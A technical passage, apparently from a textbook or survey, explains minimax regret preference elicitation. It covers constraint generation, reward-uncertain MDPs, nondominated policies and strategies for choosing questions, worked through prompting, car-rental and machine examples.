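The first simplification is to find the worst case for each factor's local values in advance. In the comparison of W with V, the worst case is 0.9 for delay and −0.2 for intrusion. These numbers are the local regrets, and with them fixed, the program only has to choose the scaling constants.

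To search for the best alternative car, the program uses a mixed integer program (MIP), an optimization problem in which the formulas are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. A variable Z is 1 if the alternative has a particular setting of a factor and 0 otherwise. Further constraints ensure that overlapping factors agree about their shared attributes and that the car is one the company can supply. For factor j, let r(s) be the local regret when the alternative has setting s. The factor contributes λⱼ·r(s) for whichever setting has Z(s) = 1, which is a product of two unknowns. The program therefore introduces another variable Y(s) for each setting, with

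0 ≤ Y(s) ≤ M·Z(s) and Σ Y(s) = λⱼ,

where M is any number at least as large as λⱼ can be. If Z(s) is 0, Y(s) must also be 0. Only one setting has Z(s) = 1, so its Y(s) must equal λⱼ, and the factor's contribution becomes Σ r(s)·Y(s), which is linear.

This gives the max regret of one car. Constraint generation finds the car with the smallest max regret without needing a separate constraint for every alternative car and every corner of the feasible set. It treats the problem as a game against an imaginary adversary. The program recommends an option, the adversary replies with the witness that gives that option the most regret, and the program adds the witness to a list. The program then looks for the option with the smallest max regret against the list. In the prompting example, the game takes three rounds.

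| Round | Witnesses on the list | Best option against the list | Largest loss on the list | True max regret | Adversary's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | W (arbitrary) | 0 | 0.32 | V, with delay mattering most |
| 2 | One | V | 0 | 0.25 | W, with intrusion mattering most |
| 3 | Two | V | 0.25 | 0.25 | Nothing worse |

In the last round, against the list, waiting would lose 0.32 and calling 0.30, so V is the best available. The adversary can't find a loss greater than 0.25 for V, which proves the answer is exact. A list of two witnesses was enough, and the program never had to calculate the max regret of calling.

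Braziunas and Boutilier report that recomputing the recommendation for the car-rental problem took about a second. When the options are products in a database, the program doesn't need an MIP. For the 186 apartments in their other test problem, it can calculate all 34,410 pairwise regrets directly. Keeping a list of strong alternatives makes this faster, because the work then grows in proportion to the number of products rather than its square.

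### Calculating regret for policies

In an MDP, the options are policies, and each policy corresponds to a list f of visitation frequencies. The problem becomes

min over f, max over g and r of [r·g − r·f],

where g is the adversary's policy and r is any reward function that satisfies Cr ≤ d. Both f and g must be possible frequencies, which means that visits to each state have to add up. In the machine example, let h and q be the frequencies of hard and gentle running on a new machine. The machine starts out new, and then stays new with probability 0.75 after a hard step and 1 after a gentle one, so

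h + q = 1 + 0.8(0.75h + q).

MDP solvers usually work backwards one time step at a time. Regan and Boutilier explain that this doesn't suit regret, because it would let the adversary choose the rewards separately at each time step. A gentle step could then be worth 0.6 today and 0.45 tomorrow, which no single reward function allows.

They use constraint generation instead. A master problem finds the policy with the smallest loss against the witnesses collected so far. Each witness fixes a reward function r and the value of the adversary's policy under r, so the master problem is an ordinary linear program. A subproblem then finds the max regret of that policy and supplies a new witness. The machine example runs as follows when g, the reward for a gentle step, is between 0.45 and 0.6.

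| Round | Policy from the master problem | Largest loss on the list | True max regret | New witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always hard (arbitrary) | 0 | 0.5 | Always gentle, with reward 0.6 |
| 2 | Always gentle | 0 | 0.25 | Always hard, with reward 0.45 |
| 3 | Gentle with probability 0.8 at each step | 0.167 | 0.167 | Nothing worse |

The last policy randomizes at each step while the machine is new, running it gently with probability 0.8 and hard with probability 0.2. This gives h = 0.833 and q = 3.333, so the policy is worth 0.833 + 3.333 × 0.45 = 2.333 at one end of the interval and 2.833 at the other. The best policies at those ends are worth 2.5 and 3, so the loss is 0.167 in both cases. Randomizing is a hedge, and it can also help under maximin. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example with one state and two actions in which choosing each action half the time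 achieves the best worst-case value.

The true minimax regret always lies between the largest loss on the list and the true max regret of the current policy, so the program can stop at any point with a range that contains it. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on small random MDPs, this range shrank very quickly in the early rounds.

The subproblem is the slow part. It has to choose both r and g, and the product r·g makes the objective quadratic and non-convex. Regan and Boutilier replace r·g with the value of the best policy under r, using a variable V(s) for the value of each state and Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a first. A variable I(s, a) is 1 if the adversary takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. The constraints are

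Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over the next states)

V(s) ≥ Q(s, a)

V(s) ≤ Q(s, a) + M·(1 − I(s, a)).

For the chosen action, the last two lines force V(s) to equal Q(s, a). For the other actions, a large M keeps the last line from having any effect. There is one whole-number variable for each state and action, or 900 in the small server problem.

The same variables can represent a person's advice about actions. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Benavent and Zanuttini (2018) fix I(s, a) at 1 when the person says that action a is optimal in state s. The adversary can then use only reward functions that agree with the advice. If the machine's owner says that gentle running is optimal on a new machine, the advice rules out every value of g below 0.5, and always running gently then has zero regret.

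### A faster approximation, and why exact answers are hard

A simple way to speed up the subproblem is to let the variables I(s, a) take fractional values, which turns the MIP into a linear program. The adversary's policy and its value no longer quite match, but the resulting reward function is still feasible, and solving the ordinary MDP for it gives a witness. In Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and each calculation for the server problem took less than three seconds.

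A witness found this way is real but may not be the worst one, so the program can underestimate regret but not overestimate it, and may stop too early. If it reports 0.049 with a tolerance of 0.05, the true regret could be above the tolerance. An exact calculation before the final recommendation would restore the guarantee, if there is time for one.

Probably no method can compute the minimax regret policy both exactly and quickly in every case. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved that the problem is NP-hard, which means that the time any known exact method needs can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem. This is partly because the worst reward function can be at any corner of the feasible set, and a box with 900 unknowns has 2⁹⁰⁰ corners. Maximin is easier because a fixed policy's worst value is the minimum of a linear function, which a linear program can find without checking every corner.

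Related problems are no easier. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) considers a finite list of possible MDPs that can differ in their transition probabilities as well as their rewards. Even finding the best single deterministic policy is NP-hard. If only the rewards differed and the policy could be randomized, the problem would be easy, because the master problem alone would give the answer. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard, according to *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

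Lutz and colleagues also ask what happens if a team can prepare several policies in advance and choose one after learning which MDP is the true one. In their experiments, going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in regret, often to almost zero. For the machine, preparing both policies and learning g before the first step would eliminate regret. Elicitation provides less information, because the answers usually leave part of the reward function unknown.

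### Keeping only the policies that could be best

The adversary always replies with a policy that is optimal for some feasible reward function. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, call such policies nondominated. A program that has a list of them can replace the MIP with one small linear program per policy, which finds the feasible reward function that gives that policy the biggest advantage over the current recommendation. On very small random MDPs, with three to seven states, this took about a tenth as long as the MIP method. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses the set of policies that could still be optimal when it analyses which behaviours to ask people to compare.

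To build the list, Regan and Boutilier start with the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. They then try changing one action in one state and look for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list. If there is one, they add the best policy for that reward function. The list is complete when no single change helps under any feasible reward function. This takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the length of the list, but the list may be extremely long.

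Its length depends mainly on the number of unknown rewards, which additive structure greatly reduces. If the reward is a sum of terms for different attributes, a policy's value depends only on how often each attribute level occurs. The program needs the discounted expected number of long delays, for example, but not which of the thousands of states they happened in. Regan and Boutilier tested this with 64 states described by six yes-or-no attributes, one to four of which affected the reward.

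| Attributes in the reward | Reward parameters | Average number of nondominated policies | Average time to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states made far less difference. With two reward attributes, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the average number of nondominated policies only from about 3 to 11. In 2011, Regan and Boutilier also developed exact and approximate algorithms specifically for additive rewards.

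Regan and Boutilier used a more realistic model of dementia care, which resembles the prompting example but has a 14-step task and prompts of several strengths. The reward is the sum of terms for finishing the task, making progress, delay and prompting. The model has 3,012 combinations of state and action but only 12 reward parameters. Even 12 parameters is well beyond the range of the table, so a complete list is impractical for a system that has to respond quickly.

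### The error from an incomplete list

A program can keep only some of the nondominated policies if it knows how much the missing ones matter. Let ε be the most that the missing policies could add to the best available value under any feasible reward function. Suppose the program finds a policy f whose largest loss against the incomplete list is δ. Under any reward function, the best policy of all is worth at most ε more than the best on the list, which is worth at most δ more than f. The max regret of f is therefore at most δ + ε. Since a shorter list can only help f, δ is no larger than the true minimax regret, and so f is within ε of the best possible guarantee. (Regan and Boutilier give a looser margin of 2ε.)

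If the list for the machine contains only "always gentle", the program recommends that policy and calculates a loss δ of zero. The missing policy, "always hard", is better by 0.25 when g is 0.45, so ε is 0.25. The sum δ + ε is therefore 0.25, which equals the max regret of always running gently. With this approximation, unlike the one with fractional variables, it is still safe to stop when δ + ε is below the tolerance.

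The method that Regan and Boutilier introduced in 2011 for building the list calculates ε, which the original method doesn't. Each policy on the list is the best of those listed in some region of the feasible set. Within a region, the error is a convex function of the reward, so it is largest at a corner. The program calculates the error at each corner and adds the best policy for the reward function at the corner where it is largest. In random MDPs, 500 policies brought the error below 1% of its initial value, and 2,000 brought it to nearly 0.1%.

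This preparation can take hours, but the analyst can do it before the respondent sees any questions. Each answer then shrinks the feasible set, and some policies on the list stop being optimal anywhere in it. For example, if the machine's owner says that g is at least 0.5, "always hard" has no advantage left and the program can drop it. To make this check quickly, the program stores, for each policy, a reward function under which that policy was optimal. If that function is still feasible, the policy stays. Otherwise, a small linear program searches for another feasible reward function under which the policy is the best on the list.

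Dropping policies makes room for new ones that matter in the smaller feasible set. In the dementia model, Regan and Boutilier limited the list to less than 5% of all nondominated policies so that regret could be calculated within a second. They allowed ten seconds for updating the list while the respondent thought about each question. With a fixed list, the upper bound on regret stopped falling at about 18% of its initial value, because ε stayed the same however many questions the respondent answered. With an updated list of about the same size, the bound fell to zero.

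## How the next question is chosen

After the relative's answers, the minimax regret is 0.25, which is above the tolerance of 0.05, so the program has to ask another question. It can ask about any unknown, using any probability between that unknown's bounds. The relative has to wait while the program calculates the effect of every possible answer, so the main strategies differ in how much of that calculation they attempt.

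### Halving the largest gap

Halve-largest-gap is the simplest strategy. The program picks the unknown with the largest gap between its lower and upper bounds and asks whether its value is at least the midpoint, so either answer halves the gap. Among the local values in the prompting example, v_D has a gap of 0.6 and v_P has a gap of 0.5, so the program asks whether v_D is at least 0.6.

These widths are in local units, so comparing them directly can be misleading. The scaling constant for delay is between 0.1 and 0.4, so the gap in v_D corresponds to between 0.06 and 0.24 in utility. The gap in v_P corresponds to between 0.1 and 0.2, and may matter more.

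The strategy doesn't need to compute regret to choose a question. Regan and Boutilier point out that the program needs regret only to decide when to stop, and could compute it once every few questions. The number of questions it can take is also limited. In an MDP, suppose every reward has a gap of at most Δ and the program recommends the policy that is best at the midpoints. The true rewards are within Δ/2 of the midpoints, and any policy's visitation frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ). Each policy's value is then within Δ/(2(1 − γ)) of its value at the midpoints, so the recommended policy can lose at most Δ/(1 − γ).

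With 900 unknown rewards between 0 and 1, five rounds of halving take 4,500 questions and reduce Δ to 1/32. The largest possible loss is then about 3% of the highest value a policy could have. That is more questions than a person could be expected to answer, and many of them would concern rewards that don't affect the decision.

Some recent methods extend the idea to feasible sets that aren't boxes. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) sets a probability and a payoff in each question using the set's analytic centre, the point that maximizes the product of the distances to the sides. In a box, this point is the midpoint of every interval. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) also uses the current feasible set to design each question, which asks for a choice between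 two products.

Narrowing down the whole utility function has one real advantage, which is that the result still holds if the available options change. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point against minimax regret. A small regret over one set of policies doesn't show that the program has learned the person's preferences, so the guarantee may fail for another set. The paper adds that regret-based elicitation bounds the loss afterwards but doesn't say in advance how many questions it will take. (Halve-largest-gap does, though the number is large.)

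The same paper shows how to turn regret into a measure of learning. Suppose the person's true weights form a vector u of length 1, and the program has to choose a vector û of length 1 to match it. The best choice is u itself, with a value of u·u = 1, so the regret of û is

1 − u·û = ‖u − û‖²/2.

If this regret is at most ε²/2 for every feasible u, then û is within ε of the true weights. An analyst who expects to reuse the answers for many decisions may want this stronger result, but reaching it usually takes more questions than a single decision requires.

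### Asking about the current solution

The current-solution strategy starts from the recommended option and its witness. Only parameters that affect the difference between the two can contribute to the regret, and the program asks about the one that contributes most. For structured utilities, Braziunas and Boutilier give each local value the score

λ × |C| × gap/2.

C is the local value's coefficient in the witness's utility minus its coefficient in the recommended option's utility, before multiplying by the scaling constant λ. If both options have the same setting of a factor, that setting's value cancels and C is 0, as it is for most parameters in a large model. λ takes its worst-case value. The gap is divided by two because a midpoint question removes half of it.

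In the prompting example, the program recommends V (prompt), and the witness is W (wait) with λ_P = 0.4, λ_D = 0.1 and both local values at 0.3. The regret is

u(W) − u(V) = λ_P(1 − v_P) − λ_D·v_D = 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25.

The coefficients of both local values are −1, because only the prompting option uses them. The score for v_P is 0.4 × 1 × 0.5/2 = 0.10, and the score for v_D is 0.1 × 1 × 0.6/2 = 0.03. Although v_D has the wider gap, delay has little weight in this worst case, so the current-solution strategy ranks a query about v_P above one about v_D.

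The program scores questions about scaling constants in a similar way, holding the local values at their worst-case levels. The coefficient of λ_P is then 1 − v_P = 0.7, which gives a score of 0.7 × 0.2/2 = 0.07. The coefficient of λ_D is −0.3, which gives 0.3 × 0.3/2 = 0.045. λ_T has a score of 0 because it cancels. These scores are in the same units as those for local values, so the program can rank all the questions together. If the reference isn't the worst outcome, λ is the difference between two unknown anchor utilities, and each has its own score.

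For MDPs, Regan and Boutilier weight the gap by visitation frequency. If f is the recommended policy and g the witness, the program asks about the state and action with the largest value of

max{f(s, a), g(s, a)} × gap(s, a).

A reward that neither policy ever collects gets a score of 0, however uncertain it is.

The machine example can show the difference if it has a second unknown. Suppose a breakdown is now the worst outcome, and a step on a worn machine has a reward w between 0 and 0.25. A gentle step has a reward between 0.45 and 0.6. The program can choose only between "always hard" and "always gentle", and neither causes breakdowns. It recommends "always hard", which could lose up to 0.5.

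| Unknown reward | Gap | Larger frequency | Weighted gap | Regret after yes | Regret after no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle step | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Worn step | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.625 | 0.1875 | 0.5 |

The halve-largest-gap strategy would ask about the worn step, and the current-solution strategy would ask about the gentle step. For each question, one of the two answers leaves regret at 0.5, but the other answer lowers regret more when the question is about the gentle step.

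Unlike the structured version, the MDP version can select questions about rewards that don't affect the regret. If both policies begin with the same warm-up step, that step's reward adds equally to both values and cancels from the regret. The step's weighted gap can still be large, because the formula uses the larger of the two policies' frequencies rather than the difference between them. Replacing the maximum with |g(s, a) − f(s, a)| would remove such questions.

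Scoring questions takes very little time once the program knows the current solution, but finding that solution takes much longer. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) argues that regret calculations are too slow for real-time use when the underlying optimization is hard. Its method instead picks questions from a pool of solutions prepared in advance, favouring those that look good or remain uncertain, and then fits the weights that make the person's answers most likely. This is faster and doesn't require perfect answers, but it doesn't limit the worst-case loss. Speed also depends on the problem. For example, Braziunas and Boutilier could update their car-rental recommendation in about a second. Regan and Boutilier add that an approximate solution is enough for choosing questions.

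### Scoring a comparison

A comparison query cuts the feasible set diagonally, so there is no midpoint to use. Braziunas and Boutilier draw a rectangle from the bounds on the two values and mark the worst-case point in it. If the answer removes that point, they assume the new worst case is at one of the two points where the diagonal meets the edge of the rectangle. They score the query by the resulting drop in regret.

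Suppose the relative compares the factor anchor outcomes for delay and intrusion to find out whether λ_D is at least λ_P. The worst case has λ_D = 0.1 and λ_P = 0.4. The line λ_D = λ_P meets the edge of the rectangle at two points, where both values are 0.2 and where both are 0.4. The regret 0.7λ_P − 0.3λ_D is 0.25 in the worst case, 0.08 at the first point and 0.16 at the second. The score is therefore 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, slightly lower than the score for the question about v_P.

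Local comparisons can score even higher. In the version that combines delay and intrusion into one factor, "some delay, verbal prompt" has a local value x between 0.3 and 0.8, and "long delay, no intrusion" has a local value y between 0.4 and 0.9. If the program recommends prompting and waiting is the witness, the regret is λ(y − x), which is largest at x = 0.3 and y = 0.9. The regret is 0 where x = y, so comparing the two values scores 0.6λ. A midpoint question about either value scores only 0.25λ.

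All these scores assume a helpful answer. If the relative prefers a long delay without intrusion to some delay with a prompt, the worst-case point doesn't move and the regret between the two options doesn't fall.

### What each answer would do

With three options, it is easy to recalculate minimax regret after every possible answer and check how well the scores predict the result.

| Question | Score | Minimax regret after yes | Minimax regret after no |
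|---|---|---|---|
| Is v_P at least 0.55? | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Is λ_D at least λ_P? | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Is λ_P at least 0.3? | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Is λ_D at least 0.25? | 0.045 | 0.22 | 0.185 |
| Is v_D at least 0.6? | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The highest-scoring question may leave minimax regret at 0.25, while the two lowest-scoring questions reduce it whatever the relative answers. This can happen because the score uses only one witness for one recommended option, but minimax regret depends on all options and their witnesses.

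If the relative says yes about v_P, the regret of prompting against waiting falls from 0.25 to 0.15, the 0.10 drop that the score predicts. But prompting could still lose 0.17 against calling, so the witness changes and the minimax regret is 0.17. If the relative says no, the worst case for prompting remains possible, so its max regret stays at 0.25. The max regret of waiting falls from 0.32 to 0.27, which is still too high for waiting to replace prompting.

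A yes to the question about v_D lowers the regret of prompting by 0.03, again as predicted. A no doesn't lower the regret of prompting, but it rules out the cases where a short delay is nearly as good as none. This lowers the max regret of waiting from 0.32 to 0.20, and waiting becomes the recommendation. The score doesn't count this drop because it is in the regret of a different option.

A question that scores 0 can still be useful. λ_T cancels from the comparison, but the three constants sum to 1, so a bound on λ_T also limits λ_D + λ_P. If the relative says that λ_T is below 0.45, minimax regret falls to 0.235.

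In the long run, the current-solution strategy does better than the table suggests, because the program recalculates the scores after each answer, so an answer that doesn't reduce regret at once can still be useful later. After a yes about v_P, the witness is calling, with λ_D at 0.4. The score for v_D rises from 0.03 to 0.4 × 0.6/2 = 0.12, which moves it from last to first in the ranking. After a no about v_P, a program that uses only bound queries asks about λ_P, and regret falls to 0.225 after a yes or 0.20 after a no. Without the earlier answer, a yes about λ_P would have left regret at 0.25.

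### Looking one answer ahead

The program could also fill in the whole table before each question and choose from it. Wang and Boutilier studied three ways of doing this for standard gambles about outcomes, letting the gamble's probability p vary instead of fixing it at the midpoint.

One approach is to choose the question whose less helpful answer gives the lowest regret. As p rises, a yes becomes more informative and a no less informative, so regret after a yes never rises and regret after a no never falls. Both are made up of straight-line pieces, so the program can find the best p quickly by looking for where they cross.

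For v_P that point is 0.35, where regret falls to 0.23 after either answer. Asking at the midpoint, 0.55, did not guarantee a reduction. The best guarantee comes from asking whether v_D is at least 0.64, which lowers regret to 0.216 after either answer. No choice of p guarantees a reduction for λ_P, because a yes always leaves regret at 0.25.

Under this rule, the program stalls with regret still positive if every available question has a possible answer that wouldn't help. This happened within five questions in all of Wang and Boutilier's test runs.

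Averaging the regret after the two answers avoids that but can select a question whose answer is already known. In the prompting example, the lowest average comes from asking whether λ_D is at least 0.1. A no would reduce regret to 0.05 and a yes would leave it at 0.25, for an average of 0.15. But the current bounds already put λ_D at 0.1 or higher, so the relative can only say yes. The bounds then stay the same, and the program selects the same question again.

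The remedy is to weight the regret after each answer by that answer's probability. If λ_D is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.4, the best question is whether it is at least 0.2. A yes has probability 2/3 and gives a regret of 0.22, while a no has probability 1/3 and gives 0.14, so the expected regret is 0.193. Wang and Boutilier proved that, under this rule, some question has a positive expected improvement whenever regret is above zero. The probabilities affect only the choice of question, so if they are wrong, the person may need to answer more questions, but the final guarantee still holds.

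In this small example, then, the current-solution strategy asks about v_P, worst-case lookahead asks about v_D, and expected improvement asks about λ_D.

Lookahead takes more computation than the current-solution strategy. In Wang and Boutilier's setting, the work grows in proportion to the number of outcomes and the square of the number of options, which is manageable for a few hundred products but not for 61 billion cars. Even if the program only tried midpoints, the car-rental model's 378 parameters would require 756 regret calculations before each question, while the current-solution strategy needs one. At about a second per calculation, the relative would wait more than twelve minutes for each lookahead question.

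### The value of information

An analyst with a probability distribution over utility functions can drop regret and choose the question that would most improve the expected result. This improvement, called the expected value of information, is the average utility of the best option after hearing the answer, minus the utility of the best option now.

With the same even prior over the four unknowns, prompting has the highest expected utility, 0.765. If the relative says that λ_D is at least 0.25, prompting is still best, at 0.735. If the relative says it isn't, waiting is best, at 0.825. The average is 0.78, so asking the question raises expected utility by 0.015. Midpoint questions about v_P and v_D would each raise it by about 0.011, and one about λ_P would raise it by about 0.004.

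These values are small because the relative would often get the same recommendation without being asked. A question that can't change the recommendation has zero value by this measure, even if it greatly reduces the uncertainty.

Braziunas and Boutilier used this approach in 2005 for questions about one factor at a time. When the distribution of each local value is a mixture of uniform distributions, a formula gives the best probability to ask about. Choosing a question in the car-rental model took about a second. But after an average of 20 to 30 questions, every remaining question had zero value, and the program had to choose at random.

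### Planning several questions together

There can be something worth learning even when each single question has zero value. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with seven outcomes. One is safe, with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8. The other six form a ring. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes in the ring, with utilities above 0.9, and dislikes the other four, with utilities below 0.1. The program isn't told which two the person loves. It can choose either the safe outcome or an even chance between any two neighbours in the ring.

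The safe outcome is worth 0.75 on average, and a gamble chosen blindly is worth 0.35. Suppose the program asks about one outcome and learns that the person loves it. The other favourite could be on either side, so the best gamble is worth

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.725.

That is still below 0.75. If the person dislikes the outcome, the best gamble is worth even less. No single answer changes the decision, so a program that looks one question ahead asks nothing and chooses the safe outcome.

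Two or three questions (2⅔ on average if the answers are error-free) would identify both favourites and raise the value to 0.95. Boutilier gave each question a penalty of 0.02, which comes to about 0.05 in total for a gain of 0.20.

To find such plans, he treated elicitation as a partially observable MDP. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The program's actions are to ask a question, which carries a penalty, or to make a final decision, which ends the process. The program uses each answer to update a probability distribution over utility functions, and the best policy maps every distribution that could arise to a question or decision.

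This takes much more computation. For a problem with four outcomes and six decisions, preparing the policy took more than three hours on a computer of the time. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the main phase took 240,000 updates at 0.57 seconds each, or about 38 hours. The program does this work before the person sees any questions, and choosing a question afterwards takes a few hundredths of a second. The results were still approximate, and Boutilier reports that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

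*Preference Construction* (2025) plans during the conversation instead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates possible sequences of questions and answers from the current position and spends more time on the promising ones. The program doesn't have to prepare for positions that never come up. But its objective is to reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences, so it could plan an efficient series of questions about something that doesn't affect the decision. Using the fall in minimax regret as the objective would fix that, but it would require calculating regret for every simulated answer.

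### Counting the respondent's effort

Questions about full outcomes and questions with probabilities are likely to take more effort to answer, so Braziunas and Boutilier suggest scaling each question's score by a factor that reflects the effort its type requires. Effort could also differ within a type, for example with the number of attributes a question mentions.

Suppose an anchor bound query takes twice as much effort as a local bound query, and a comparison of anchor outcomes takes four-fifths as much as a local bound query. Dividing the scores by effort gives 0.1125 for the comparison between λ_D and λ_P, 0.10 for v_P, 0.035 for λ_P, 0.03 for v_D and 0.0225 for λ_D. The comparison moves into first place, and λ_D drops below v_D. The ranking therefore depends on the effort figures. Braziunas and Boutilier didn't use effort figures in their experiments. They compared strategies that allow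 different types of question, including some with no questions about full outcomes.

The respondent may also be a machine. In Regan and Boutilier's server problem, a server must run an intensive optimization and simulation to work out how useful a given amount of resource would be. Answering each question therefore takes computing time, and taking a few extra seconds to choose a better one may be worthwhile.

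Effort also explains why the program doesn't ask which option is best. In the prompting example, asking whether prompting is better than waiting would reduce regret to 0.20 after either answer, a better guarantee than any bound query on the four unknowns gives. Calling can beat waiting by at most 0.20, so it can't beat the better of waiting and prompting by more than that. The question is reasonable with three attributes, but with 26, or with two policies that play out over hundreds of steps, the person would have to do the work that the program is supposed to do for them.

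### When to stop

Questioning usually stops when minimax regret falls below the tolerance. An analyst who wants a provably optimal decision can set the tolerance to zero, but the last questions are often the hardest because they separate nearly equal options.

If the loss from asking a question is measured in the same units as utility, another safe rule is to stop once the recommended option's max regret, δ, is below the loss from asking a single question. Further information can improve the result by at most δ. For instance, if each question loses 0.01 and the minimax regret is 0.008, even a question that settled everything wouldn't be worth asking. A larger δ doesn't always justify continuing, since even a regret of 0.25 may be impossible to reduce without losing more from the questions than the improvement is worth.

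Stopping when the next question has a low predicted benefit is riskier. Wang and Boutilier use such a threshold for simplicity, but with worst-case lookahead the predicted benefit can be zero while regret is still large. The program in Boutilier's ring example would stop before asking its first question and miss a gain of 0.20. Sequential planning avoids this by treating the final decision as an available action, so the program stops when no series of questions is worth its total cost.

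The respondent can also end the process. If the relative stops after two questions, the program can still recommend the option with the smallest max regret and report how far it might fall short of the best option. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) describes a procedure that lets users skip questions, stop early or give no feedback at all, for products with many attributes of which only a few matter to the user. A skipped question leaves the feasible set unchanged, so a program using the current-solution strategy would pick the same question again unless it removes that question from the list.

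## How many questions simulated users had to answer

Researchers can't tell in advance how many questions the current-solution strategy will need, so they have run it on simulated users and counted. A simulated user is a utility or reward function that the experimenter draws at random and hides from the program. If the hidden value of v_P is 0.6, the answer to "Is v_P at least 0.59?" is yes, and the answer to "Is v_P at least 0.61?" is no. The question counts are therefore for an ideal respondent, who never hesitates, gets tired or makes a mistake. The hidden function also has exactly the structure that the program assumes, so it is always in the feasible set.

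### Cars and apartments

In 2007, Braziunas and Boutilier tested their four-way division of questions on two rental problems.

| | Car rental | Apartments |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | 26, with two to nine levels each | 8, with two to 33 levels each |
| Options | About 61 billion configurations, limited by ten rules | 186 apartments in a database |
| Factors | 13, with at most five attributes each | 5 |
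| Utility parameters | 378 | 156 |

The results for each problem are averages over 20 random users, each with a random set of starting bounds. The upper anchor bounds were drawn from 1 to 50, the lower anchor bounds from −50 to −1, and the bounds on local values from 0 to 1. The experiment compared six versions of the current-solution strategy, each with a different set of permitted questions. None used anchor comparisons.

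| Permitted questions | Sharp early drop in regret? | Regret reaches zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Local comparisons only | No | No |
| Local comparisons, with a local bound query when no comparison looks useful | Yes | No |
| Local bounds only | Yes | No |
| Local comparisons and local bounds | Yes | No |
| Local bounds and anchor bounds | Yes | Yes |
| Local comparisons, local bounds and anchor bounds | Yes | Yes |

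In the car-rental problem, minimax regret initially fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, or about one question for every nine parameters. Bisecting every parameter to within 0.01 could take 2,646 questions.

Local comparisons alone worked well for about the first ten questions and then fell behind. A comparison shows which of two settings is better but not by how much, and the program chose comparisons at random when it couldn't use its scores to find a useful one. The curve for local bounds and comparisons together was almost identical to the curve for local bounds alone. Since including comparisons neither saved nor added questions, a program can use them to spare the respondent some of the harder bound queries.

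The experiment counted all types of question equally. If it had measured effort instead of the number of questions, the two strategies with anchor queries would look worse.

### Why local questions stop short of zero

Only the strategies with anchor queries reached zero regret because the others never learned anything new about the scaling constants. The prompting example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the relative answers so many local questions that the program knows both local values exactly, and both are 0.6. The bounds on the constants are still 0.2 to 0.4 for λ_P and 0.1 to 0.4 for λ_D. Waiting is then better than prompting by

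0.4λ_P − 0.6λ_D,

which can be as high as 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. Calling can beat prompting by at most 0.04, so the max regret of prompting is 0.10. Waiting and calling have max regrets of 0.20 and 0.30. Local questions have therefore reduced minimax regret from 0.25 to 0.10, and no further local question can lower it. A single anchor bound query can. If the relative says that λ_D is at least 0.25, minimax regret falls to 0.04. If the relative says it isn't, waiting becomes the recommendation, with a max regret of 0.07.

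Braziunas and Boutilier concluded that an analyst can often avoid the demanding global questions, or save them for cases that need a very strict guarantee. Their results support this for the starting bounds they used, but the regret that remains after local questions depends on how tightly the constants are already bounded. If the relative had said nothing about the constants, so that λ_P could be anywhere from 0 to 1, exact local values would leave a minimax regret of 0.40 instead of 0.10. An analyst who starts without bounds on the constants will probably need anchor queries early.

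### Random MDPs

Regan and Boutilier ran the first tests on MDPs in 2009. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. Every action could lead to only a few states, and the discount factor was 0.95. They drew the true rewards uniformly from a fixed interval and put random bounds on each one.

The experiment combined two ways of choosing the policy (minimax regret and maximin) with two ways of choosing the question (the current-solution strategy and halve-largest-gap). After every answer, the researchers measured each policy's max regret, lowest possible value and true regret. True regret is how much the policy actually loses compared with the best policy for the hidden reward function, so a real analyst can't calculate it.

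With minimax regret and the current-solution strategy, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. At the end, the reward intervals still had 67.8% of their original total length. Halve-largest-gap narrowed them much further, to 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly.

The current-solution strategy saved questions by concentrating them on a few of the 1,000 state-action pairs in the 20 MDPs. Simulated users answered up to eight questions about each of these and none about most pairs. Eight midpoint questions shrink an interval to 1/256 of its original width, so a few rewards ended up with very narrow bounds while many others kept their original ones.

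The program needed many of the questions to prove that a policy it had already found was good. True regret was close to zero after fewer than 50 questions, about half the number needed for the proof. The same thing can happen in the machine example. Suppose the program must choose between always running hard and always running gently. The reward for a gentle step is really 0.55, and the program has narrowed it to between 0.45 and 0.6. It recommends gentle running, which is the best policy, but can't rule out a loss of 0.25. If it then asks whether the reward is at least 0.525, the user says yes, and max regret falls to zero without changing the recommendation.

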